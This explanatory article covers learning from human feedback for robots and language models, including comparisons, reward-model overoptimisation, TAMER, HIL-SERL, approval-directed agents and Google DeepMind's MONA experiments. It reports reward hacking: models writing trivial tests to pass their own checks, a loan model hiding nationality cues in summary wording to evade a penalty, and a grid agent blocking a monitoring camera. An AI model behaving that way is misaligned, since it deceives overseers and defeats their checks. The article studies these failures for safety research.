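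Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, most agents learned a good deal, but results varied widely. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the game's score, because people gave credit for getting closer to the next car, while the score counted only cars passed. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

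The researchers used about 900 comparisons to train the hopper to do backflips, a task with no existing reward, and it landed upright each time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time, while the hopper accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but the resulting backflip looked clumsier.

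Christiano and colleagues reported that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) gave a figure of around 0.1%. The settings for the Atari games fit the first figure, since 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips come to 275,000 of the 50 million training steps, or 0.55%. That is still several hundred times the rate in Christiano's coin example, but it was low enough to bring the cost of feedback close to the cost of computing. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one game cost about $25, so asking people fewer questions would not have saved much more.

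### Why compare instead of score?

A score out of 100 carries several bits of information, while a comparison carries only one. Two scores can also be turned into a comparison by checking which is higher. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether comparisons derived from scores are as accurate as direct ones, using seven tasks on a crowdsourcing site. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give scores or to compare pairs, then converted the scores into comparisons and counted the errors.

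*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) found that people who compared the sizes of circles were wrong 6% of the time, while people who estimated each size separately put them in the wrong order 17% of the time. For guessing ages from photographs, the error rates were 13% and 17%. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks and more accurate in six. The exception was rating advertising taglines, which had no right answer, so the researchers could only measure how often people disagreed. People evidently don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting the scores.

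Subtracting scores also magnifies noise. Suppose one delivery route deserves 50 points and another 50.5, and the overseer's scores are typically off by 5. Separate scores will put the routes in the wrong order about 47% of the time. If the overseer looks at both routes together and misjudges the difference by only 0.5, the order is wrong about 16% of the time. This works only if the error in a comparison shrinks when the options are similar. Shah and colleagues showed that comparisons work better when their noise is low enough to make up for the lost detail. They advised collecting a few scores and a few comparisons on questions with known answers before choosing a method.

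For robots, the evidence favours comparisons over scores. Christiano and colleagues found that reward models for the simulated robots worked much better when they learned from comparisons, because the size of the true rewards varied so much. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to use comparisons. Its reward model, also called Robometer, learned from over a million recordings of robots and people. A successful recording can be labelled with progress rising steadily from 0 to 1, but it's unclear what number to give a robot that lifts a cup and then drops it. Ranking a success above a failure is easy, so the researchers generated such pairs automatically, along with pairs in which one video partly ran backwards.

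Christiano also suggested replacing scores with comparisons. The overseer supplies a function C(a, a′) that measures how much better action a is than action a′ in the same situation. Swapping the actions must change only the sign, so C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a). Two agents propose actions a and a′ and receive rewards of C(a, a′) and C(a′, a) respectively, so one gains what the other loses.

This game makes sense even if the overseer's preferences are inconsistent. Suppose the overseer prefers leaving a parcel at the desk to leaving it in a locker, the locker to reception, and reception to the desk, each by 1 point, and prefers all three to a stairwell. No way of scoring the options individually can match these preferences. At the game's equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its strategy, each agent proposes the desk, the locker and reception equally often and never proposes the stairwell.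 More generally, an agent at equilibrium won't do anything clearly worse than another option it could have thought of. In practice, the robot can carry out only one of the two proposed actions, so the overseer has to guess how the other would have turned out, which brings back some of the noise.

### When the reward model is wrong

A reward model learns from a limited set of clips, but the policy keeps changing and reaches situations that no clip showed. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, some agents in the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies. Leike and colleagues explained that the reward model's predictions are unreliable in unfamiliar situations, and when they are too high, the policy learns to seek those situations out. This kind of reward hacking can happen even if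 every human answer was correct, unlike the case of the simulated hand, which fooled people by only seeming to grasp a ball.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Since asking people about every stage of training would cost too much, they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for the human, trained smaller proxy models on its answers, and optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the curve for reinforcement learning as

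R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's choices have moved from those of the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and on how much data it learned from. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at d ≈ 2.7 and is gone by d ≈ 7.4, after which the policy is worse than before training. Rafailov and colleagues found that the same curve fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

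Recent systems show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model trained against a medical marking scheme reached its best gold score, 31.2%, around step 240. By step 600 the gold score had dropped, while the proxy score had climbed to 72%. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. The damage comes from errors that favour particular behaviour. A reward model that overrates everything by the same amount need not cause a decline because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, it still ranks every option correctly.

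How much optimisation can a given number of comparisons support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an answer from a simplified model in which the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation has nothing left to gain and risks exploiting errors. Below that, the policy leaves some of the available improvement unused. The returns to data are poor, since under this law raising the gain by 41% means squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from a thousand to a million.

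Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with language models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted the results closely. But for the smallest reward model, a curve in ln M without the square root fitted almost equally well. They also used a gold model in place of people, and selected or reweighted ready-made responses instead of training a policy. The general lesson about slow returns is therefore better supported than the exact formula.

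### The wrong drawer

The best evidence from robots shows that training can make a robot succeed more often while also making a particular failure more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle of several drawers, with Robometer supplying the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from a baseline of 17.2%, and the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the researchers instead based the reward on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

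They then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before this training, 24.2% after training on Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record. The estimated gap of 14 points between the two kinds of training is uncertain by about 10 points either way, but it agrees with the simulation.

On average, Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, at 0.64 against 0.61. The average for all attempts was only 0.32, because most failures achieved very little. An idealised learner that is penalised for moving away from its starting policy multiplies the probability of each behaviour by e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Under gentle optimisation, any outcome that scores above the average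 becomes more common. If every attempt received the average score for its type, then with β = 0.5 successes would rise from 17% to 29% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while attempts that achieved little would become less common. Under stronger optimisation, the very highest scores matter most. In one set of runs, wrong-drawer attempts received those scores, and the success rate fell.

The usual checks miss this. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but that figure mostly reflects the easy failures. It scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. An engineer who saw the 85% figure and a rising success rate would have had no reason to worry.

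Luo and colleagues turned their explanation into a test to run before training. The test is to let the initial policy make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes, and check whether any unwanted outcome scores above the attempts it could replace. The test was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In a second task, stacking a red cube while ignoring a decoy, the test correctly identified the one arrangement of three in which training would go wrong. In that arrangement, the rate of stacking the decoy rose from 20% to 69%.

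In their fix, the simulator puts every object that the instruction didn't mention back where it started after each attempt, then renders the pictures again for Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer therefore earns no reward. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded about as often as the others. The fix needs a simulator during training, and the researchers tried it on only two tasks.

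The more general remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Watching a random sample of attempts can at least reveal the problem. After training on Robometer, about a quarter of the simulated arm's attempts ended with the wrong drawer open, so a person who watched fifty at random would expect to see this twelve or thirteen times.

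## How well does it work on real robots?

The arm in the drawer experiments could already open some drawers before its training with rewards began. A harder test of ratings is to train a robot that starts with no skill and learns only from a person's button presses. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) ran that test in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, using the TAMER algorithm on Nexi, a wheeled humanoid robot at the MIT Media Lab. They described this as the first time a robot had been successfully taught purely by human ratings that followed no set procedure.

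### Nexi

The overseer moved an object around the room, and Nexi had to learn how to behave towards it. The state consisted of the object's distance in metres and its direction as an angle, both measured using infrared motion-capture cameras. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. A turn lasted 2.5 seconds and the other actions 1.5 seconds. Each move forward covered about 11 centimetres.

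The overseer held a remote control made for slide presentations. One button gave +1 and another −1, a third switched learning on and off, and a fourth was for stopping the robot when it was about to hit something. TAMER applied each rating to what Nexi had been doing 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier.

To predict the rating for a left turn, the program averaged the ratings of earlier left turns that Nexi had made with the object in a similar position. With 100 left turns on record, it used the nearest 10. It also shrank each old rating towards 0, by more if the object had been further from its present position. Without this, one or two early negative ratings could have stopped Nexi from turning left no matter where the object was.

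The same program learned five behaviours. Only the ratings and the way the overseer moved the object changed.

| Behaviour | What Nexi had to do | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Face the object, drive up to it and stop | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach the object and stop about 60 cm away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn its back on the object without driving forward | 5.9 | 7.9 |
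| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is close in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move as if repelled when the object is behind it, otherwise stay still | 7.3 | 16.4 |

"Go to" was not necessarily the hardest behaviour, because it was taught first. By the time the overseer taught the other four, he had half a day more practice, a better teaching strategy and an improved setup. He was also the paper's first author and the inventor of TAMER. According to the Media Lab's project page, *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement*, the aim is to let "ordinary, non-technical users" train a robot, but none took part in this study. The times also come from successful sessions and leave out the unsuccessful ones before them.

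Nearly all the failures came from mismatches between what the overseer saw happening and what the program registered. One mismatch was over which action was under way. Nexi needed time to accelerate, so it kept rolling forward briefly after the program switched to a right turn. If the overseer liked the rolling and pressed +1 nine tenths of a second after the switch, the program gave all the credit to the right turn, because it credited only actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the press. Knox and colleagues made the actions last longer to give the overseer time to see and respond to each one.

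The other mismatch, which ruined the most sessions, was in the object's position. When the object left the cameras' range, the program kept using its last known position. It then recorded the overseer's ratings as if Nexi were responding to an object there, rather than where the object actually was. An alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object solved this, and the remaining four behaviours then succeeded in consecutive sessions.

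Simulations rarely have these problems, so TAMER's results in Tetris did not reveal them. Showing the overseer only what the robot senses may help. Knox and colleagues mention an experiment in which people demonstrated a task for a robot. Those limited to the robot's view did the task worse than those with a video feed, but their demonstrations were better training data.

### A TurtleBot and a pink ball

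MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, it chose to drive forward or backward, rotate either way, or do nothing. The program worked from measurements of how much of two colours appeared in different parts of the image, one for a pink ball and one for a cylinder with an orange top. The overseer, who could not see these measurements, gave ratings of +1, +4 or −1 with a Nintendo Wii controller.

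The TurtleBot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, including the time spent checking that they worked. It made about 3,600 decisions every two minutes, far more than anyone could rate separately. Three of the behaviours were simple responses to the ball, such as following it, or approaching when it was far away and backing off when it was near.

The overseer had to build the other two behaviors from simpler ones. For one, the overseer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then taught the same for the cylinder. With both objects present, the robot went back and forth between them. For the other, the overseer borrowed a method from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball. The overseer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a single reward of +4 for the whole journey. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder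 without the ball.

The +4 could do this because it used a different eligibility trace (COACH's fading record of earlier actions). For ordinary ratings, an action's share of the credit halved about every half second. For a +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, longer than the training session.

On the same robot, TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the other two. It tended to forget earlier training as it learned new behaviours. After the cylinder training, for example, the robot drifted off course on its way back to the ball.

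The trainer was again one of the paper's authors and used the teaching style that COACH was designed for. MacGlashan and colleagues also presented the results as qualitative and gave no success rates over repeated trials. The two studies show that a skilled overseer can teach a robot simple movements within minutes if engineers have already reduced its choices to four or five actions and its sensor input to the few quantities that matter.

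### Adding demonstrations and corrections

A robot that folds laundry faces a less simplified problem. It may have to set the positions of a dozen joints fifty times a second, using only camera images and the current position of its arms. The recent systems described here therefore start from demonstrations, and most let a person take over while the robot practises.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, presented a system of this kind called HIL-SERL. An operator prepares and runs the training for each task as follows:

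1. The operator steers the arm by hand to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task. This takes around five minutes.
2. A classifier learns to tell the two apart. During training it gives a positive reward when the task looks finished and 0 otherwise.
3. The operator gives 20 to 30 demonstrations.
4. The robot practises while the operator watches, ready to take over with a device called a SpaceMouse if the arm gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from both the robot's actions and the operator's.

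The tasks included fitting a memory card into a computer, assembling a car dashboard with two arms, and whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials of every individual task. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, though threading a timing belt took 6. A perfect score in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Robots that only copied human data succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, with a similar number of demonstrations and corrections in most tasks.

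For three tasks, Luo and colleagues also removed parts of the method, which shows what each part contributed:

| What the robot learned from | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards and 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Copying people, without rewards | 29% | 41% | 46% |
| The full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

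Training on rewards alone produced no successes, probably because an untrained robot almost never completes such a task by accident and so has no reward to learn from. These results don't show that frequent ratings would fail too, since Nexi's overseer could praise every small improvement, not just a completed task. The pan task shows that corrections aren't always necessary, but on the dashboard task, even ten times the usual number of demonstrations couldn't make up for the lack of corrections.

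The robots that copied people often failed, while those trained with rewards seldom did and were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt instead of 9.6. Copying doesn't train a robot to be faster than the people it learns from. With rewards and a discount factor below 1, an earlier success is worth more, so the robot learns to drop wasted movements even though nobody rated its speed.

However, if the operator keeps taking over for long stretches and finishing the job, the algorithm overestimates how good the robot's clumsy positions are, because success followed them. Luo and colleagues advise short, specific corrections, with the robot exploring by itself in between. In their runs, the share of time under human control fell to 0 as training went on.

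Researchers were still using this recipe in 2026. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each of five tasks on a real arm with 20 demonstrations and continues with SpaceMouse corrections. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several systems that use human takeovers to improve *vision-language-action models*, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction such as "make me an espresso" into movements.

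### One judgment for a whole attempt

The company Physical Intelligence has used success labels to improve such a model. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. They refined it with further demonstrations of each task, then let it practise on a pair of robot arms. People judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and sometimes took over to correct a mistake.

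A single verdict on several minutes of folding doesn't reveal which movements were good. To work that out, the researchers converted the verdict into rewards of −1 for every time step, 0 at the end of a success, and a large penalty at the end of a failure. A second network, the *value function*, learned to predict the total reward still to come. On the way to a success, that total is minus the number of steps remaining. The advantage of what the robot did over N steps is then

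A = (rewards over the N steps) + (predicted value afterwards) − (predicted value before)

Suppose the network predicts that a half-folded shirt needs 400 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 320. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, which means the robot is 30 steps further along than predicted. If the robot had dropped the shirt and the new prediction had been 450, the advantage would have been −100.

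The training program labels each action "positive" or "negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, and the model learns which movements go with each label. When the robot is running, the model receives the label "positive" and produces the movements that go with it. It can therefore learn from failed attempts without copying them. The overseer judges only the finished attempt, and the value function is used to evaluate individual actions, whereas in COACH the overseer judges each action against the robot's usual behaviour.

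Practice more than doubled the model's successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate, compared with training on demonstrations alone. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

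In two of the experiments, nobody corrected the robot during practice, so the results isolate the effect of the success labels. In the first, the robot folded T-shirts and shorts over two rounds of 300 attempts each. Its success rate passed 90% after the first round, and its successes per hour rose by 50% overall. In the second, the researchers laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar face down, and counted only folds with the collar up as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time, which shows that people's judgments were enough to remove a specific mistake.

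Box assembly also used corrections, so its results can't be separated in this way. Each round had 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human takeovers. Successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. Each attempt could last up to ten minutes, so one round could take up to 160 hours of robot time. People also had to reset the scene and label the attempts, two of the jobs Amin and colleagues would like to automate.

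They treat corrections as useful for fixing large mistakes and getting the robot past obstacles it would not overcome alone, but not for details such as speed. Taking over disrupts the robot's work, and even experts do it inconsistently. Yet the training program labels every correction "positive", however clumsy. HIL-SERL depends less on corrections being good, because its algorithm can learn from the rewards that a correction was poor.

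Neither system makes much use of comparisons. Amin and colleagues mention an earlier system, GRAPE, that used human preferences to improve how a vision-language-action model picks things up and puts them down. For tasks like theirs, one advantage of judging success or failure is that a person can do it after watching a single attempt. But two attempts that succeed in the same time earn the same reward, even if one was much rougher, unless the raters also check for roughness.

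### Letting an AI judge the attempts

HIL-SERL's classifier shows that an AI judge can take little effort to build when it only has to recognise the end of one task. Its accuracy on test images was usually above 95%, but it judges every moment of an attempt, so small error rates add up. Suppose it wrongly labels 1% of unfinished moments as successes, and an attempt contains 100 of them. If the errors were independent, 63% of failed attempts would earn a reward at some point. Real errors tend to cluster in particular situations, which the robot can then learn to reproduce. Luo and colleagues dealt with this by collecting extra examples of the situations the classifier got wrong.

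The value function in the laundry experiments estimates progress as well as success. Amin and colleagues found that its predictions dropped when the robot made a mistake and rose when the work went quickly. They trained it on people's verdicts and the time each attempt took. People continued to label new attempts, and the network only converted their verdicts into scores for individual movements.

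General-purpose judges also score tasks that nobody has labelled for them. One is Robometer, whose scores led the arm to open the wrong drawer more often. Google lists success detection among the abilities of *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, a model that plans and reasons for robots. A general judge could save people a great deal of labelling, but it may be wrong about the task at hand even if it is reliable on most others. A classifier for one task is easier to check, because people can test it on that task in an afternoon.

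### Robots in late 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced what Google DeepMind called its most capable vision-language-action model, released on November 10, 2026. A news report by Song Ziqiao (宋子乔, 2026), *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while another Google model kept track of the overall job.

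Apptronik's chief executive said that performance had improved markedly after a few more weeks of training and had dropped only slightly on the real line. The trial was a proof of concept, and the companies did not disclose how many attempts it included, how long it lasted or how fast the robot worked. If there were 100 attempts, a 96% result would be consistent with a true success rate of about 90% to 98%. A person may also need to stand by if the robot fails once in every 25 attempts.

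None of this is evidence for ratings in particular, because the additional training could have used demonstrations, rewards or both. Google DeepMind trained the previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, for its demonstrations with a mix of remote control by people, video examples and simulation, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*. That model appeared in July 2026. It could control a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips, but The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* noted that DeepMind's own figures showed it was slow and clumsy at the most fiddly tasks.

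Such robots are also still unusual. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, which presented the July model, Parada (2026) wrote that most robots follow a program or a remote operator through narrow, repetitive sequences. The direct evidence for human judgments as a training signal comes from smaller experiments, mainly those with the shirts and the memory card. In both, the robot also learned from demonstrations, and a person could see at a glance whether it had finished the task.

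## Why might judging each action be safer than giving the robot a goal?

The shirt-folding robot learned to favour movements that tended to lead to success, whether or not anyone could see why they worked. This becomes a danger as machines grow more capable. If draping a sleeve over the camera led to more verdicts of "success", the algorithm would reinforce that too.

In 2014, Christiano proposed an alternative that he called *approval-directed* behaviour. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent that chooses every action by estimating how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then taking the one with the highest expected rating. A *goal-directed* agent instead picks whichever action it expects to bring about a certain result.

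Suppose the delivery robot could wedge a fire door open today and save a minute on every later round. A robot with the goal of fast deliveries has a reason to do it, even when nobody is looking. An approval-directed robot wedges the door only if it predicts that the overseer, after thinking about it, would rate this above the alternatives. The time saved on later rounds affects its choice only as much as it would affect the overseer's rating.

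### What Christiano hoped to gain

An AI with the wrong goal might never correct the mistake by itself, because nothing is wrong by the standard of that goal. Christiano worried that designers could also lock in subtler errors, such as bad starting beliefs or a bad theory of how to make decisions. An approval-directed agent requires its designers to decide much less in advance. In a situation nobody foresaw, it does what the overseer would most approve of, which includes looking for flaws in its own design if the overseer would want that.

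He also expected mistakes in the set-up to do less damage. If an apathetic overseer rates everything superficially, the agent does sloppy work, and somebody soon notices unless the overseer approved of hiding it. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem, because people who found it would interfere with the goal. If an approval-directed agent turns out cleverer than expected, the only problem is that it can't use all its cleverness, and people can fix that by trial and error.

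This argument works when the errors in the ratings are random, but it is weaker when they favour particular actions, as they did for the robot arm that learned to open the wrong drawer.

Finally, the overseer and the agent can improve together. Choosing a goal for a very powerful agent means deciding which futures are good, and a person would need extraordinary intelligence to do that well. Judging the next action of a weaker agent takes far less intelligence. That agent can then help its overseer judge a somewhat stronger agent, and so on. This works only if each overseer can recognise a real improvement and approves of making it.

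The drawback is that the agent acts only on ideas that look good both to itself and to the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits what it can do. A chess program, for example, should play good moves even when its overseer wouldn't recognize them as good. Christiano's main answer was to strengthen the overseer. The overseer can have hours to think, assistants and powerful computers, because the agent only has to predict the rating. The overseer can also judge smaller steps, such as which lines of play the program explores instead of which move it makes. A system that makes billions of small, sensible decisions a second could be much smarter than the person whose judgment each decision follows.

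### The bridge

Even an honest and well-informed overseer can cause an accident by using the rating scale badly. In Christiano's example, an agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge. It believes that the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all the others, the agent should expect a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, so it crosses.

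One of the two remedies Christiano suggested is to make the ratings reflect how good or bad each result is. A needless detour wastes a few minutes, so it might get 0.995, while driving onto a collapsing bridge gets 0.

| How the overseer rates | Action | If the bridge holds (99%) | If it collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action in hindsight gets 1 | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
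| | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| By how good the result is | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Detour | 0.995 | 1 | 0.99505 |

The detour now has a slightly higher expected rating than crossing. If a needless detour were rated 0.98, the detour's expected rating would be about 0.980 and the agent would cross. For the agent to take the detour, the penalty for needless caution has to stay below about a hundredth of the penalty for a collapse. For a one-in-a-million danger, it has to stay below about a millionth, and a predictor trained on human ratings is unlikely to be that precise.

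The other remedy is to assign a rating of 1 to the action that was best based on what the agent knew. Crossing then gets a high rating only if the agent knew the bridge was safe. This avoids the tiny differences, but the overseer has to find out what the agent believed. Christiano thought the overseer should probably use both remedies, and in high-stakes situations should sometimes make the agent ask even when it has predicted the answer correctly.

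The problem arises because the overseer knows more than the agent. If the overseer also thought the risk was 1%, the detour would look best to both and would get the rating of 1. The overseer's extra information therefore helps only if the ratings allow for what the agent could not have known. An overseer who praised the delivery robot for its lucky dash round the blind corner would fail to make that allowance.

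### Could a goal come back in?

The agent has to think to predict what the overseer would approve of, and that thinking might itself be goal-directed. For example, it might run a calculation because it expects the result to improve its predictions. Christiano replied that the agent can choose its internal steps by approval too, and run the calculation because the overseer would rate that step highly. He thought such an agent might even be safer than one that maximizes approval directly. It wouldn't look for mistakes in the overseer's ratings, because the overseer wouldn't approve of that. At the lowest level, the agent doesn't choose its steps at all, since a processor moves data because the program instructs it to, as it does in goal-directed systems.

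The reply describes how such an agent should work inside, but not how to ensure that training produces one. Christiano accepted this for methods that search through many possible agents and keep those that behave well in tests. Such a search gives people little control over how an agent reaches its decisions, and an agent that earned high approval in every test might not seek approval anywhere else. He compared this to evolution, which selected humans for having children, though humans often pursue other things.

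In 2014 he thought it unlikely that anyone would build a whole AI this way. He later changed his mind on both points, coming to expect that AI systems would be trained almost entirely by such methods and that they could probably be approval-directed. The original essay calls the problem of internal goals probably the most important question for further research.

The agent can also take on goals from the overseer. Christiano's instruction was to rate an action higher if the overseer expects it to have better consequences, so the agent serves the overseer's aims. Nothing in the scheme protects other people if those aims are bad. Whether the agent stays approval-directed also depends on the overseer, who can approve or disapprove of changes to the way it makes decisions. Christiano saw this as an advantage, because the overseer can become wiser while keeping the same values. But a person who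 thinks about a question for long enough may change priorities or become convinced that the real world is a simulation. He therefore preferred to have the agent predict what someone would say after a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, which keeps the judgment close to ordinary life but gives up some foresight.

### MONA: a short horizon with a far-sighted rating

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method and tested it. The method addresses what they call *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The method's name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", or short-sighted learning from far-sighted ratings.

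An ordinary learner maximizes the expected discounted sum of its rewards. A learner trained with MONA chooses its action to maximize only

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward for the action and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. This amounts to a discount factor of 0, as in TAMER. Knox and Stone used a low discount factor because it prevents positive circuits, while Farquhar and colleagues use it so that the learner gains nothing now from rewards it could collect later.

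Suppose the delivery robot can unplug a scanner that detects damaged parcels. Unplugging it earns no immediate reward, but lets the robot throw parcels about and gain 3 extra points on its next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, unplugging the scanner is worth 2.7 to an ordinary learner. Under MONA, it is worth only the overseer's forecast. An overseer who doesn't recognize the plan can still discourage it by giving unplugging the scanner 0.1, because it looks like an odd way to deliver parcels, and picking up the next parcel 0.5.

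For this to work, the forecast must not use what happened after the action. In *MONA*, a blog post about the experiments, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah let the forecast use almost anything else, including an explanation from the agent or thousands of hours of human research. They also distinguish the method from *process supervision*, which often means rating each step but training the system to maximize the sum of the ratings. A system trained that way can still gain from an early step that makes high ratings easier to earn later.

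### Three tests

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a programming problem in words, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the program. A second copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but wasn't told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. Farquhar and colleagues measured real performance with separate tests that weren't used in training. They gave both methods the same ratings, so the methods differed only in whether the program's reward also counted as reward for writing the tests.

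After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. That program passes all ten tests and is eight characters shorter than one that sorts, which raises the reward by another 0.016. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on the separate tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

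The researchers had told the model that it was a "bad programmer", because otherwise it solved the problems too well to show any improvement. So the experiment shows how the two methods differ, but not how MONA would affect a model that is trying to program well.

In the second test, the model decided on loan applications. It first summarised an application, and was penalised for any hint of the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only the summary. In the invented data, accepting was always right for Welsh applicants and wrong for English ones. Judging by whether applicants earned more than they spent gave the right decision only 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

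The ordinary learner never named a nationality, but it scored almost perfectly because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it wrote of "a very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English teacher with the same figures, it wrote of "very little disposable income". When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality, the ordinary learner's score fell sharply, while the MONA learner's stayed near 0.4.

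In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model gained by mentioning nationality, and it still used hints. This suggests that the penalty hadn't taught the model to hide what it was doing. The researchers think it was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training. They also gave its summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy's decisions earned almost as much as the trained model's, so the hints worked with little coordination between writing the summary and making the decision. Later the trained model earned more because it got better at reading its own hints.

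The third test is the closest to robotics, though it is only a four-by-four grid. An agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent gains 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. Pushing in one box in ten moves scores 0.9. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both, which scores 1.75 even if it takes 25 moves. An ordinary learner that looks far enough ahead blocks the camera. An agent trained with MONA, using approval based on a policy that does the job properly, pushes in one box and stops.

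Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the rates for a neural-network version of this test from data released by Farquhar and colleagues. In 91.5% of cases, the ordinary learner blocked the camera and scored twice, and in 7.7% it did the job as intended. The MONA learner did the job as intended in 99.9% of cases and never hacked. These figures confirm the published contrast but do not come from a second full training run.

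Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA works only by keeping the agent from discovering the trick. They started training from an agent that already blocked the camera every time. It unlearned the trick in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the proper behaviour.

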